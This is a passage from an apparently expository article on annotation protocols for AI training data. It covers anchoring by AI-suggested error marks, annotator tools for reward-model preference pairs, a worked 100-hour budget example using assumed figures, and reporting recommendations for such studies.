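| Planted error led to a lower score | 86% | 76% |

The time per segment, which determines how much text annotators get through in an hour, fell by only 10%. The time per error span fell by more than half, but this figure is misleading because GPT-4 had supplied 1.51 spans per segment before annotators started work.

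Seen this way, the result is similar to that of Riley and colleagues, who had professional translators review automatic MQM marks. Reviewing took 12% less time than annotating from scratch for Chinese-to-English translations and 2% less for English-to-German ones. The translators left fewer than half of the automatic marks unchanged and added about two new marks for each automatic one. They still had to read the whole translation, so the automatic marks could save them little time.

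The stronger argument for AI marks is that they improve the annotations. Annotators' scores in ESA correlated at about 0.24 with WMT's MQM scores, and at 0.29 when annotators saw AI marks. When correlations are this low, information grows roughly with their square, so each segment yielded nearly 50% more information about the MQM score, and each hour about 65% more. But the researchers had prompted GPT-4 to produce MQM-style errors, so its marks may have pulled annotators' scores towards the standard used to judge those scores. Riley and colleagues instead judged annotations against ones that people had checked twice without AI marks, and also found that automatic marks improved quality in nearly every comparison.

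AI marks can anchor annotators, who may then stay too close to the suggestions. Zouhar and colleagues planted errors that were deliberately left out of GPT-4's marks. Annotators with AI marks found more of these errors than those without, so the marks didn't stop them from searching the rest of the text. However, they were less likely to give the damaged version a lower score. Average scores were also 5 points lower with AI marks. Some of that drop may be an improvement, because annotators working alone miss many errors, but some may come from seeing a text that is already marked.

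Riley and colleagues measured the opposite mistake, accepting false error marks, by planting them on text in which three people had found no error. Translators left 12.8% of the planted marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. A few translators accounted for much of this. The median translators kept 8.8% and 13.5% respectively, while one kept 78.8%.

These rates give a rough idea of how much damage anchoring does. Translators deleted 29% of the automatic marks for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. If every deleted mark was false, and false marks survived as often as planted ones, about 4 and 9 of every 100 automatic marks, respectively, were false but left in place. The AI's own false marks are probably more convincing than marks planted on random words, so the true numbers could be higher.

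Anchoring does the most harm in evaluation, where it can favour particular systems. A GPT-4 translation system ranked first both on GPT-4's own error marks and with the annotators who saw them. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that using a different model to mark the errors could reduce this bias. A time saving of 2–12% doesn't justify the risk in a test set. In training data, better error coverage may justify it, provided that annotators judge some items without AI marks so the developer can measure the effect.

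Leaving items out of human annotation saves more time. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of segments, and annotators added none in almost 90% of those. Giving every segment in which GPT-4 found no errors a perfect score, without using the human judgements, changed the order of only one pair of systems. Developers should still have people check a random sample of the omitted items, because otherwise any error that the AI always overlooks will go undetected.

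Other tools improve labels but probably slow annotators down. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues compared three ways for people to check preference pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on the task and what to look for, and to 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. In another experiment, checking by AI models alone added 0.1 points.

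The gain with tools is eight times the gain without them, but this ratio is unreliable because the gain without tools is only 0.4 points. Reward models trained on the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before this experiment. Compared with the notes alone, search engines and AI assistants multiplied the gain by 2.9. If gains rise in proportion to the number of pairs, the tools are worth using unless they make each judgement take about three times as long. Looking up whether water harms cast iron takes a minute, but checking a legal argument could take much longer than reading it. AI-written notes could also anchor annotators' judgements, which this experiment doesn't measure.

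### A budget of 100 hours

Suppose a developer has 100 annotator hours to train and test a reward model for answers like those about the pan, and wants to know whether span annotation is worth the extra time. The hours, speeds and pilot results in this example are assumed.

Four annotators start with a pilot on 40 pairs. Two make plain comparisons of the first 20 pairs and add spans to their comparisons of the other 20, while the other two do the reverse. One annotator in each group begins with spans. Nobody reads the same pair twice, and every pair gets two plain comparisons and two with spans.

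| Assumed pilot result | Comparison | Comparison with spans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per pair | 250 s | 320 s |
| Both annotators chose the same winner | 25 of 40 pairs | 25 of 40 pairs |
| Both annotators marked the same paragraph as worst | | 37 of 80 answers |

The pilot takes 12.7 hours. By the break-even rule, a comparison with spans has to carry 320/250 = 1.28 times as much information as a plain one.

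The repeated items show how noisy the judgements are. If annotators make independent errors and are right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement on 25 of 40 pairs, or 62.5%, implies that they are right 75% of the time, so each verdict carries 0.19 bits. The richer protocol must yield 0.24 bits to break even. Its verdict supplies 0.19, so the marks must supply the other 0.05.

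We assume that each answer has four paragraphs, each equally likely to be the worst. If two annotators each pick the worst with probability q and otherwise choose at random among the other three, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)²/3. Agreement on 37 of 80 answers, or 46%, gives a q of 0.65. Each mark therefore gives 0.51 bits about which paragraph is worst, so marking both answers gives about 1 bit. Span annotation breaks even if 5% of that information helps the reward model.

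The pilot is too small to measure noise well. The standard error of the verdict agreement is 7.7 percentage points, so a verdict could easily carry between 0.07 and 0.31 bits. But even if each verdict carried 0.31 bits and each mark only 0.36, 12% of the marks' information would be enough. If the richer protocol took 600 seconds instead of 320, 26% would be needed with the original figures. The decision therefore depends mostly on how much of the marks' information the training method can use, which the pilot can't measure.

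Since that remains unknown, the developer could mark half of the training pairs. In Zaidan and colleagues' film-review experiment, marking half of the reviews brought nearly all of the benefit of marking every one. The budget might then look like this:

| Use | Hours (assumed) | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 12.7 | 80 comparisons, 80 comparisons with spans |
| Test set | 25.0 | 360 comparisons |
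| Golden questions and repeated items | 5.0 | 72 comparisons |
| Training, without spans | 25.1 | 362 pairs |
| Training, with spans | 32.2 | 362 pairs |

Spending all the training hours on one protocol would produce 825 pairs without spans or 645 with them. One annotator judges each test pair, without AI marks. The developer should choose the test pairs at random, because pairs chosen for difficulty would not show how the reward model performs on ordinary ones. If the model agrees with about 70% of the test labels, 360 pairs give a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

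Halfway through the training hours, the developer can train two reward models on equal annotator time, one with spans and one without. A gap of about seven points on this test set would be clear evidence for the better protocol, which could get the remaining hours. A smaller gap would be a reason to keep the even split. The later training pairs can also come from prompts on which the current reward model does badly.

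### What a study should report

Few of the studies so far give everything needed to calculate information per hour. A study of feedback protocols should report:

- the time for each item and annotator, with a rule for removing breaks, and the length of each item in words
- how many answers each annotator gave, and in what order they used the protocols
- the individual answers, including those to repeated items, so that others can calculate more than a single kappa
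- all the paid hours, including training, failed checks and work that the researchers threw away
- what AI suggestions annotators saw, and how often they accepted false marks or missed planted errors
- the final result for equal hours as well as for equal numbers of items, with a margin of error
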